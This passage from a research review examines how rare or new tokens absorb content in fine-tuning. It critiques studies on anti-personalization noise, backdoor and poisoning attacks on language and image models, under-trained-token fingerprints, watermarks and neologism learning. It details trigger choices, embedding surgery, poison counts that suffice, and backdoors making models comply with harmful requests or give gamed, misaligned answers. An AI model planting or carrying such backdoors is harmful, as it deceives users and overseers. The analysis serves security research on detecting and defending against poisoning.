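| PhotoGuard | Fixed model | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| AdvDM | Fixed model | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Glaze | Fixed model, shifts the art style | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| MetaCloak | Several stand-ins, randomly transformed photographs | −0.35 | −0.53 |
| FSMG | One stand-in, already fine-tuned | −0.43 | −0.54 |
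| EASPL | Several stand-ins, fine-tuned along the way | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| ASPL | One stand-in, fine-tuned along the way | −0.67 | −0.52 |

All seven protections lowered both scores, and the four that simulate fine-tuning lowered them most. This shows that the protections interfere with personalization, but not how. Liu and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the protections work by attaching noise to the identifier.

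Liu and colleagues report that random noise does no harm when it is as strong as the computed noise. The training photographs would share this random noise too, so sharing alone can't explain the damage. Stable Diffusion trains on a compressed version of each picture, and compression may discard much of the random noise while preserving noise computed to survive it. The study gives no figures for the comparison between random and computed noise, although it is one of the most important in the study.

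They also point out that the generated portraits look worse than the altered photographs, in which the noise is faint. The model seems to have learned a general concept of distortion and exaggerated it, since copying the pixels should have produced portraits that looked about as good as the photographs.

Finally, Liu and colleagues measured the altered photographs with CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and texts in a common space. The alterations had moved the photographs away from descriptions of a person in that space, and a simple classifier was more likely to label them as noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that the photographs no longer match the word "person", so the model associates them with the identifier instead. This evidence is indirect, because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP-type encoder for captions but a different encoder to compress pictures, and a photograph's position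 in CLIP's image space therefore plays no part in the fine-tuning.

### The noise token as a test

If the identifier absorbs the noise because nothing else in the caption describes it, giving the noise its own token should prevent this. Liu and colleagues tried this by adding a "noise token", a rare string plus a short descriptive phrase, to the captions of the altered photographs. The captions of the ordinary pictures and the prompts used after training stated that the noise was absent.

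In the toy model, the identifier and the noise token would each absorb part of the noise unless one of them already had a suitable meaning. The descriptive phrase may provide that meaning.

Liu and colleagues combined the noise token with two other measures. They cleaned the photographs with image-restoration software before training, and during generation they steered the model away from a description of poor-quality pictures. They treated the noise token and this steering as a single module and never tested them separately. Their results for altered photographs were:

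| | Without the module: identity, quality | With the module: identity, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs as altered | −0.27, −0.43 | 0.16, 0.04 |
| Photographs restored first | −0.22, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.51 |

The module made a large difference. In the pictures Liu and colleagues show, a model trained this way generates a clean face when prompted with the identifier. When prompted with the noise token, it generates a pattern much like the one the identifier produces after ordinary training on altered photographs. These pictures are the most direct evidence that the noise can move from one token to another.

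The module raised quality scores by 0.46 without restoration and 0.49 with it, and identity scores by 0.43 and 0.47 respectively. If it helped by drawing noise away from the identifier, it should have helped less once restoration had removed most of the noise. Restoration may leave some noise or add artifacts, which the token could also absorb. But a simpler explanation is that much of the gain came from steering the model towards better-looking pictures, which would help with or without noise.

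The full method also outperformed ordinary training on unaltered photographs, which had no noise to remove. It scored 0.14 for identity and 0.54 for quality, compared with −0.13 and 0.15 for ordinary training. On photographs altered by each of the seven protections, it still did better than ordinary training on clean ones. Undoing the damage alone could at best match clean training, so some of the improvement must have come from restoration and steering.

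Another experiment in the study conflicts with the first. It tested the method before and after a new attack aimed at the restoration step. Before the attack, adding the module to full restoration lowered the average of the two scores from 0.29 to 0.10. After the attack, adding it raised the average from −0.01 to 0.08. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the attack reduced the average less with the module, but that version also started from a lower average.

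They also compared four noise tokens and concluded that rare or abstract tokens hold the noise better than common descriptions. The comparison can't support this, because all four contained a rare string and a descriptive phrase, and none consisted of ordinary words alone. The results varied enormously:

| Noise token | Identity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First rare string, first phrase | 0.21 | 0.48 |
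| Second rare string, second phrase | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Second rare string, third phrase | −0.34 | 0.01 |
| Third rare string, fourth phrase | −0.49 | −0.73 |

The gap between the best and worst tokens is larger than the gap between clean training and training under the strongest protection. The two phrases that share a rare string have similar averages, which might suggest that the string matters more, but the first and fourth phrases are close in meaning and there is only one example of each. Isolating rarity would require testing the same phrases with a rare string, with an equally exclusive common word, and with neither.

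Chance may also account for some of the variation. The study's main results are −0.67 and −0.52 for ordinary training on photographs altered with ASPL, its default protection, but its comparison of modules starts from −0.27 and −0.43, apparently under the same conditions. With only four people and four training photographs of each, a few failed runs could shift the averages considerably. Liu and colleagues chose the best noise token after trying various combinations, so its scores probably also overstate its performance somewhat.

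### Is it a shortcut?

As with the dog and the grain, an image model has to reproduce both the face and the noise, although Liu and colleagues describe it as linking the identifier to one or the other. The low identity scores could mean that the model failed to learn the face, or that it learned the face but drew it under heavy distortion, since a face-recognition program would struggle in either case.

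Ruiz and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 0.000005 for Stable Diffusion, and Liu and colleagues used a tenth of that for the same number of steps. Even with clean photographs, their average identity score was slightly below zero, about what unrelated faces would give. Training may have stopped early, at the stage when the toy model predicts that the easy pattern will dominate. Liu and colleagues tracked picture quality during training, but a single quality score can't show whether the models learned the noise before the face.

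Another explanation doesn't require the model to take a shortcut by favouring an easy pattern over a hard one. If the noise badly distorts the compressed version of a photograph, the model may be learning exactly what it receives. *CAT* (2025), a study of how well protections hold up, notes that some protections target the whole diffusion model, while others, such as Glaze, focus on the encoder that compresses the picture. The identifier would still end up carrying noise, because the noise is in every picture of the subject and in no others.

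Longer training would help distinguish the two explanations. It should bring out the face if the compressed photographs still contain a recognizable one, but it cannot recover a face that the distortion has destroyed. The high identity scores with the noise token suggest that the face survives, since the model could hardly have learned it otherwise. Face-restoration software could have filled in missing details in the restored photographs, so the best evidence comes from the unrestored ones, where the identity score still rose from −0.27 to 0.16.

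Later research supports the effect more than the explanation. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) describes the same loss of quality after DreamBooth training on altered photographs. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) defines protection as making a model fine-tuned on the altered pictures fail to reproduce the subject's identity or style. A protection could meet that definition whether the noise is attached to the identifier, to the word "person" or to the model's output in general.

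*ConceptPrism* provides more independent support for the general idea, because its tokens separate different kinds of content. But its residual tokens would probably not capture protective noise, because the method assigns whatever all the photographs share to the subject. Noise that looks similar in every photograph would therefore go to the target token, as the orange background did.

Rarity is the least supported part of this account. Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise goes into the identifier partly because it is rarely used, but all their main experiments used the same identifier, "sks". It was also the only word that appeared with the altered photographs and not with the ordinary pictures, which is enough to explain the result. The orange background also suggests that this exclusive pairing is the cause, since *ConceptPrism* does not rely on finding a rare token and its target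 token can start from random values.

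## Why do poisoning attacks use rare triggers, and do they need to?

An image model that links "sks" to camera grain has learned an association nobody intended. An attacker who plants a backdoor relies on the same learning process but chooses the trigger and the behaviour. Attackers usually choose a rare word or string as the trigger, for three reasons. A common word such as "the" would set off the behaviour constantly, and someone would notice. A common word also already has a meaning, which would compete with the planted behaviour. Finally, the model's next owner will probably train it further on clean data, where a common word would appear many times without the behaviour, gradually weakening the link between them.

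Each reason for using a rare trigger concerns rarity in a different place, and a string can be rare in one place but common in another. How often the backdoor fires by accident depends on how often users type the trigger. How much meaning the trigger already has depends on how often it occurred in pretraining. Whether the backdoor survives further training depends on how often the trigger occurs in the next owner's data.

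### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studies an attacker who publishes a tampered language model for others to download. A victim then fine-tunes the model on clean data to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. The attacker has no control over the fine-tuning but wants the finished classifier to put any text containing the trigger into a chosen class.

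The five triggers were the strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". Each occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books often used for pretraining. They are rare but not necessarily under-trained, since a few thousand appearances can update an embedding row many times.

The simplest attack is to train the model on poisoned examples before publishing it, but the victim's fine-tuning may undo this. Kurita and colleagues therefore added two measures. One, called RIPPLe, discourages changes that conflict with the fine-tuning the attacker expects. The other, embedding surgery, starts the trigger's row near those of words that already suggest the chosen class, such as "great" for positive reviews. In the toy model, v then starts above zero. The victim's data rarely contains the trigger, so fine-tuning hardly changes the row.

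The table shows how often the trigger made the model classify a text from the other class as the chosen one. "Gentle" fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 examples, and "harsh" fine-tuning used 0.00005 and batches of 8.

| Task and attacker's data | Fine-tuning | Poisoned examples only | RIPPLe | RIPPLe and surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, other film reviews | Gentle | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
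| Sentiment, other film reviews | Harsh | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Sentiment, victim's own data | Harsh | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| Toxicity, other comments | Gentle | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Toxicity, other comments | Harsh | 57.1% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Spam, victim's own data | Gentle | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |

The 97.1% for spam is misleading because that attack also ruined the filter's performance on ordinary email. In the other rows, surgery made almost no difference when RIPPLe alone already succeeded, but a large difference when the victim fine-tuned more harshly. Under harsh fine-tuning, surgery without RIPPLe achieved only 30% to 39% on sentiment, so the backdoor depended on other weights as well as the trigger's embedding.

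This also shows that a rare trigger gives a backdoor only limited protection. Harsh fine-tuning weakened the backdoor even though the clean reviews must have contained few triggers, if any. Most of the damage must therefore have come from changes to weights that all words share, which a trigger's rarity can't protect.

Kurita and colleagues then used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers for positive sentiment. The attack succeeded every time, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92%. The names are familiar but rarely appear in film reviews, so a trigger may only need to be rare in the victim's data for the backdoor to survive. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a trigger's prior meaning matters, because embedding surgery replaced the names' original rows before the poisoning began.

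### Changing a single embedding row

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) took finished classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, and trained only the trigger's embedding row until the trigger's presence produced the chosen label. They kept the row at its original length, so a check of row lengths would not have found it.

With a classifier for short film reviews, the trigger worked in every case, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 92.55%. The attack worked equally well when the researchers trained the row on Wikipedia passages with the trigger inserted, instead of on film reviews. Training the whole model on those passages, rather than just the row, reduced its accuracy to 62.39%.

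Accuracy barely changes because the model looks up the altered row only when the trigger is in the text. The drop in accuracy can therefore help estimate how often a rare trigger fires by accident. On a test set of 400,000 Amazon reviews, accuracy fell from 97.03% to 97.00%, a net loss of about 120 reviews. The same change to the row for "the" would have altered the input for nearly every review.

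The backdoor also survived three rounds of clean fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tried four combinations of poisoning and fine-tuning datasets, and the success rate afterwards was at least 98% in all of them. In the hardest combination, ordinary poisoning of the whole model had a success rate of only 34.6%. The backdoor's survival fits the earlier point that a row gets no gradient when its token is absent from the data.

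One row was enough here because, as with textual inversion, it only had to select something the model could already do. The classifier could produce both labels, and the row pushed it towards one of them.

This method does not require a rare word. Gradient descent could probably find an embedding row for a common word that forces the same label, but the classifier would then be useless for ordinary text.

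### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Attackers who can't distribute a model may still be able to publish web pages that end up in someone's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such documents it takes to poison a model. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

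The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of normal text followed by the trigger "<SUDO>" and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some variation in the amount of clean data.

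They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success much better than their share of the data.

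Neither the study nor Anthropic's summary reports how the tokenizer split "<SUDO>". A byte-pair vocabulary would contain the whole string as one token only if the string was common in the tokenizer's data or someone had added it deliberately, so it was most likely a rare sequence of fairly ordinary tokens. The study's other trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", consists of three invented Latin-sounding words and was almost certainly split into several tokens too. These results are therefore not evidence about glitch tokens or under-trained rows.

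In the toy model, clean text that doesn't contain the trigger never changes v, the trigger's contribution, which may explain why the amount of clean data mattered so little. If the trigger were instead a common word that appeared in k ordinary texts for each poisoned one, the best compromise for v would be 1/(1 + k). The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, so a word that makes up one token in a million would have appeared about 260,000 times. With 250 poisoned documents, v would be about 0.001.

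A real model could do better by using context to tell the two kinds of text apart. But Souly and colleagues didn't test a common trigger, and their near-constant count may hold only for triggers that rarely appear in clean data.

They used the three invented words to make Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. After the poisoning, similar-looking phrases sometimes also caused the switch. Further training on clean text soon stopped these false triggers but weakened the real one only slowly. The invented words are presumably absent from the clean text, so the real trigger probably weakened because shared weights changed, as in the experiments on sentiment.

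The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. Every dataset contained equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and those without it were followed by refusals. The model was therefore always trained on examples that differed mainly in whether they included the trigger.

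In further tests, the backdoors from pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so these experiments don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a finished assistant. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that more clean data did little to weaken a backdoor, but Clarke and colleagues found backdoors that hardly form without clean data. In their main experiment, described earlier, a language model learned from number lists to answer the user "Michael" in German, but only when the training data also included ordinary lists for other users.

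Extra training doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as they used on the largest mixture, it still never answered in German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. In a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and absent when all of them were poisoned.

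The effect also appeared in quite different settings:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned examples without contrast | With contrasting clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name "Michael" | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name "Michael" | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | Instructions to satisfy a grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
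| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second row, the poisoned examples contained only obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean ones contained names from the same book that are still in use. In the third row, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for minor tasks. The increase in that row is much smaller, and the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same instructions.

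If clean data works by moving the behaviour onto the trigger, removing the trigger should prevent the effect. When the researchers deleted the names from all the number lists, the model stopped answering in German in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

The account also predicts that clean data must resemble the poisoned data. In the digit experiment, the poisoned examples were images of 0 to 4 with a patch, labelled 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch produced the backdoor. When the 9,000 added images were of other digits, the error rate fell to 6.2%. Likewise, general instructions could not replace the ordinary number lists. In the grading experiment, however, a general instruction dataset raised the rate to 9.7%, so the match doesn't always have to be close.

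The toy model predicts that without contrasting data, half the behaviour should appear with or without the trigger, but the model trained only on poisoned lists produced no German. Clarke and colleagues account for this in their regression by assuming that the behaviour is tied to the task of listing numbers, which is absent from ordinary conversation. In a separate experiment with risky financial advice, the model did misbehave on every prompt until the researchers added a trigger and general instruction data.

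When the researchers added "Michael" to the prompts only after the lists had been written, 30,000 poisoned lists alone were enough to make the model answer in German 28% to 70% of the time. The regression can't explain this result.

The regression formula may reconcile the two studies. When well-matched clean data is plentiful, only the number of poisoned examples limits the trigger's share of the behaviour. Pretraining always includes plenty of ordinary text, so it should be close to this condition, while the small datasets of Clarke and colleagues were not. The comparison is rough, because the formula has no threshold and so doesn't explain why attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed while those with 250 succeeded.

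None of the triggers in the table is a rare token. But "Michael" would be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed, since any user with that name could discover the backdoor.

The results mean that defenders can't reliably test a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone. Examples that have no effect by themselves may plant a backdoor when mixed with other data.

### Single-token and multi-token triggers in image models

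An attacker can use personalization to plant a backdoor in an image model. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a few pictures whose captions name something else, so that, for example, "[V] car" produces a particular dog. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* compares backdoors planted with textual inversion and with DreamBooth.

Textual inversion let the researchers turn a whole phrase into one new token. When they did this with "beautiful car" and trained the new token's embedding on pictures of a dog, the phrase produced the dog, while "beautiful" and "car" still worked normally on their own. The user types two common words, but the model receives a single token that never occurred in pretraining. The attacker has to distribute the altered vocabulary with the model, and comparing it with the original would reveal the change.

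A new single token was a less stealthy trigger. After the researchers trained "[V]" on pictures of a drinks can, "[V]" alone produced the can, but "[V] car" produced cars with a similar texture. The token's embedding apparently held content that the model could combine with other words. When the researchers made "[V] dog" a single token instead, neither "dog" nor "[V] can" produced the can.

DreamBooth treats the same strings differently. It adds no new token for "[V]" and splits the string into three characters, so this trigger is a rare sequence of common tokens. In the sample pictures for "[V] car", "[V]" took on most of the new content. With "beautiful car" as the trigger, both words changed their meaning, as the toy model predicts when neither word is exclusive and no ordinary examples preserve their original meanings.

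The measurements show even more leakage than those pictures suggest. Across ten DreamBooth backdoors, all with "[V]" in the trigger, the models produced a recognizable car for only 21% of ordinary requests for one, and a recognizable dog for 43%. The original model succeeded every time. Textual inversion backdoors left the original model's rates almost unchanged and worked 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 44% to 100% for DreamBooth.

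This difference shouldn't be attributed to rarity, because textual inversion changes one embedding row and leaves the network unchanged, while DreamBooth changes weights that every prompt uses. The study also doesn't mention adding ordinary pictures of cars or dogs to the DreamBooth training, which might have limited the damage.

### Triggers made of ordinary words, structure or style

Common words can also form a trigger without becoming a new token. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 positive film reviews, 5% of the positive reviews in their training data, without changing any labels. The fine-tuned model, which had only 80 million parameters, then classified 99.2% of negative reviews as positive when they ended with the phrase.

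The word "seriously" alone had this effect on only 20.9% of negative reviews. A model without the backdoor misclassified about 10% of negative reviews when they contained the full phrase. The backdoored model had therefore learned to respond mainly to the combination, and a search that tests one word at a time could miss it. Moving the full phrase from the end of the review to a random place reduced the success rate to 35.2%.

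Raghuram and colleagues point out that an attacker may want innocent users to set off a backdoor by accident, in which case a short trigger of common words is the better choice. For example, an attacker who wants a classifier to favour a company needs people to mention that company.

Rare words may not work as triggers in computer code, because inserting them could break the program. In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead inserted valid statements that don't affect the program's result. They used rare words as triggers only in written comments, so that later training would seldom update the words' embeddings. They report that both kinds of trigger remained effective after fine-tuning.

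Some triggers contain no fixed words. Souly and colleagues' review of earlier research lists attacks triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style, a pattern of punctuation or a mention of events after the model's release. Structures such as the passive voice are common, so the model would need many contrasting examples to link the behaviour to anything narrower. But no list of rare tokens could include such a trigger, because it doesn't depend on particular words.

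A phrase can also act as a trigger without anyone planting it. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched an unmodified language model, RoBERTa, for short phrases that disrupt its predictions. They found strings such as "Videos Loading Replay", which look like leftovers from web pages. The researchers suggest that the model learned false associations from poorly cleaned pretraining data.

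The researchers then fine-tuned the model for six classification tasks with 16 to 64 examples per class, using a method that keeps the task close to pretraining. The best set of unplanted phrases changed 49.9% of correct predictions on average, compared with about 18% for random words. Rare single-token triggers that the researchers planted before fine-tuning changed 99.5%. The unplanted phrases did not affect models fine-tuned in the conventional way.

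### How far does rarity matter?

Most of these triggers are rare in some sense, but seldom because they consist of a rare token:

| Trigger | Its parts | What is rare |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | A rare token | The token itself |
| "Nvidia" | A familiar name | The name in film reviews |
| "<SUDO>" | Probably several ordinary tokens | The sequence |
| "tell me seriously" | Common words | The phrase at the end of a review |
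| "beautiful car" in textual inversion | Common words | The new token, but not the phrase |
| "Michael" | A common name | Nothing outside the training data |

A pattern seems to work as a backdoor trigger if it appears only in the poisoned examples and there are enough of those examples. "Michael" is the clearest case, since it worked without being rare in any other way.

Rarity matters more for keeping the backdoor hidden and intact. The evidence that rare triggers seldom fire by accident is strong, because this follows from how a model looks up its embedding rows and agrees with the tiny accuracy losses that Yang and colleagues measured. The evidence that rarity protects a backdoor during later training is more mixed. A rare trigger's row survives clean fine-tuning well, but content in shared weights can fade even if the trigger never appears. The weakest of the three reasons for using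 rare triggers is that they have little prior meaning. Familiar names worked as triggers in two studies, though neither compared them with rare tokens under the same conditions.

A direct test would be to plant the same behaviour on a rare token and on a common word that is equally exclusive to the poisoned examples, then continue training on clean text in which both appear at their natural frequencies. If rarity mainly protects a backdoor from later training, both triggers should work equally well at first, and the common word should lose its effect sooner.

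## Can a rare or new token be made to hold chosen content?

Developers also openly attach content to unusual tokens, for example to prove that a model is theirs. Their studies usually include controls that an attacker has no reason to run, so they are useful tests of how much content a token can hold, how long that content lasts and which other inputs trigger it.

### Under-trained tokens as fingerprints

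A fingerprint is a secret input that makes a model give a fixed reply. If someone copies the model and fine-tunes it, the owner can send the secret input to the copy and check for the reply. A fingerprint is a backdoor that the model's owner plants.

*UTF*, mentioned earlier, is the most direct test of whether under-trained tokens hold content better than others. Cai and colleagues used Land and Bartolo's method to pick out the most suspicious 2% of a vocabulary. They strung together 11 to 15 of these tokens as the secret input and five as the reply, then fine-tuned all of a model's weights on this one pair for 30 epochs (passes through the data). They did this with four models of about 7 billion parameters, and repeated it with three other kinds of string. Finally, they sent each model 500 random sequences of 11 to 15 tokens and counted how often it wrongly gave the secret reply:

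| Secret input | Llama-2-Chat | Vicuna | AmberChat | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random tokens | 92.6% | Not learned | 40.0% | Not learned |
| Under-trained tokens inside a readable chat | 23.8% | Not learned | 44.4% | 17.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and random tokens | 100% | 0% | 40.4% | 100% |

The comparison between under-trained and random tokens has only eight results, because it uses one pair per model and each attempt either works or fails. If both kinds of token were equally easy to learn and two of the eight attempts failed, both failures would involve random tokens 21% of the time (6 of 28 possible arrangements). The results also aren't fully independent, because Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna come from the same base model. The strings with Chinese and Japanese characters worked on all four models, although Cai and colleagues did not select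 them for being under-trained. The experiment shows that under-trained tokens can hold a reply, but it is weak evidence that they do so more reliably than other tokens.

The difference in false triggers is much larger. The training data contained no contrasting examples, so nothing stopped the model from linking the reply to a general feature of the input, such as being a string of unrelated tokens. The 500 test sequences share that feature with a random secret input. They have less in common with a secret input made of under-trained tokens, because only about one test sequence in four would contain any token from the suspicious 2%. The low false-trigger rates therefore don't show that the model recognizes its specific secret input. It might give the same reply to any string of under-trained tokens, which seems quite possible where their embedding rows are nearly identical.

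### How long a fingerprint lasts

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the fingerprinted Llama-2 model on four ordinary datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples, and the fingerprint still worked after each. They report the same result for Vicuna and AmberChat without giving figures. They attribute the fingerprint's persistence to the rarity of the tokens, but they give no comparable results for the random strings.

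Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MEraser*, replicated the fingerprint in Llama-2, AmberChat and Mistral, a model the original study had not used, and then removed it. To remove it, they trained each model on 300 examples that paired questions with answers to other questions. The fingerprint stopped working in all three models, and it didn't return when they repaired the models by training them on 600 normal examples. The same treatment erased two other kinds of fingerprint, one of which uses ordinary tokens as its trigger.

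The erasure didn't require knowing the secret input, so it must have worked by changing weights that all inputs share. Training on 300 mismatched examples erased the fingerprint, while training on 200,000 normal ones had not. The model would already give most of the replies in normal conversations, so training on them changes the shared weights little. Training on mismatched pairs disrupts how the model connects a reply to its input, which the fingerprint also depends on. Differences in training settings could also have contributed.

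Erasing the fingerprint from Llama-2 lowered the model's perplexity from 9.31 to 5.35, meaning it predicted text better. Training for thirty epochs on one pair of strings may therefore have damaged the model more than Cai and colleagues' two benchmarks showed. However, *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes under-trained tokens as having less impact on performance.

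Rare tokens may not be necessary for persistence. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the method that *UTF* tried to improve on, used ten secret inputs made of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by "FINGERPRINT". All ten led to the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Tokenizers break many Chinese characters into smaller pieces, and the researchers found those pieces in some of the datasets they later used for fine-tuning, yet they report that no fingerprints were lost.

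Short triggers such as "cf" did much worse. Models struggled to link them to a reply, and fine-tuning easily erased the link. The researchers suggest that a few tokens are not enough to support a reliable association. The secret inputs in *UTF* are long as well as under-trained, so their length may explain why the link lasts. To separate the effect of length from that of under-training, someone would have to plant the same reply on a single under-trained token and on a long string of common words.

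Instructional fingerprinting adds five ordinary examples for each secret input, mainly to keep the model from producing nonsense. These examples don't prevent false triggers. In Cai and colleagues' tests, 65.6% of random sequences triggered a fingerprint of this kind in Llama-2, and 83.4% did in Vicuna. This makes sense because ordinary text can't teach a model to tell one meaningless string from another.

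How a developer plants a fingerprint may also affect how long it lasts. *CTCC* (2025) mentions a success rate of 0% in Llama-2 and Llama-3 after further fine-tuning, and suggests this may be because LoRA preserves backdoors slightly less well than full fine-tuning.

### Why an image watermark fades

Owners of image models face the same problem when customers personalize them. One method trains the model to draw a watermark picture for the prompt "[V]". In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) took a model marked this way and fine-tuned it on pictures from the Naruto cartoon. The watermark was unrecognizable after about 800 steps.

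The captions of the cartoon pictures presumably never included "[V]", so the model had no examples that contradicted the watermark. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the watermark interferes with the model's knowledge of what words mean. When fine-tuning changes that knowledge, the watermark changes too.

Their own method hides a short message in otherwise normal pictures. Each prompt appears in training both with and without a trigger at the start. The target picture contains a fixed, faint pattern δ when the trigger is present, and matches what the original model would have drawn when it is absent. The model learns to connect δ with the trigger, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

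A simplified calculation shows why this could last longer. Let f(p) be the model's output for prompt p, so that the output with the trigger is f(p) + δ. Suppose that fine-tuning changes both by about the same amount, s(p). They become

without the trigger: f(p) + s(p)

with the trigger: f(p) + s(p) + δ

The difference is still δ, and a decoder trained to find δ in any picture can still read the message. A complete watermark picture w lacks this protection because it becomes w + s.

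Wang and colleagues could still read the message almost perfectly after 1,600 steps. A trained decoder can find a pattern that a person would miss, so this doesn't mean the message lasts twice as long as the watermark picture. But the result fits the toy model, in which contrasting examples keep new content separate from the shared words.

### New tokens in a frozen model

Fingerprinting usually changes many weights, so it can't show how much content one embedding row can hold. A cleaner test is to add a new token and train only its row while the rest of the model stays frozen, as textual inversion does for images. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed this method for language models and called it neologism embedding learning. The trained row can't affect the model's output when the new token is absent, which rules out one kind of leakage.

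In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried to make a new token stand for a chosen quality of answer in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They started the token's embedding row as a copy of the row for "accurate" or "single". They then added "Give me a ~ answer" to 700 questions, with the new token in place of "~", and trained the row on three sample answers per question that showed the chosen quality.

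The table shows how far the token moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) towards that of the training answers (100%). The next column shows the effect of replacing the token with a written description based on the model's own account of it. The last column gives two synonyms the model offered.

| Trained quality | Starting word | Token | Description | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | detailed, extensive |
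| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | exact, precise |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement, declaration |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | solitary, lone |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unmatched, unrivaled |
| Refusals | single | 95% | 76% | ineffective, unproductive |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | small, tiny |

One row was enough for every quality except long answers. It could also hold something that is hard to put into words. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a token to stand for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the token and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead.

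These results seem to conflict with earlier work on instructional fingerprinting, which Cai and colleagues cite when they note that training only the embeddings often fails to plant a fingerprint. The content may explain the difference. Gemma could already flatter people and write short answers, so the new row only had to select an existing behaviour. A fingerprint requires an arbitrary reply to a meaningless string, and the frozen layers may have no suitable behaviour to select. The new tokens also had more training, with 2,100 examples each, compared with at most 60 for an instructional fingerprint.

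Training often made the new rows unusually long. The extra length doesn't seem necessary for holding the content, because a penalty that kept the length close to 1 tended to improve results slightly when the researchers trained with several prompt wordings.

### Can a model describe the token?

Gemma could often describe the new tokens, even though it was never trained on definitions of them. For example, it described answers of the "wrong" kind as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues produced the descriptions in the table by asking Gemma twelve questions about each token and having Gemini condense the replies into an instruction. On average, these instructions were 83% as effective as the training answers, compared with 92% for the tokens themselves.

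It is less clear that Gemma has learned what the tokens mean. The questions also included the request for an answer of the trained kind, so Gemma's replies often displayed the quality as well as describing it. Gemini could have identified the quality from the style of the replies, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect it did for the frequent use of "like".

The study's best-known result involves the word "lack", which Gemma gave as one synonym for the one-sentence token. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini's median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because models respond as if the words described the quality, though people wouldn't make that association.

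Many of the synonyms simply come from the word the token started from. "Solitary" and "lone" are unrelated to using the word "like", but they are synonyms of "single", that token's starting word. "Exact" and "precise" are likewise close to "accurate". Training added new content to the row without removing the old, much as "sks" kept its association with guns.

Some of the shortening may also come from the request itself. Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap to the short training answers, and asking for an "exact" one closed 36%. A random set of adjectives would have been a useful control.

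### Moving an unwanted trait onto a prompt

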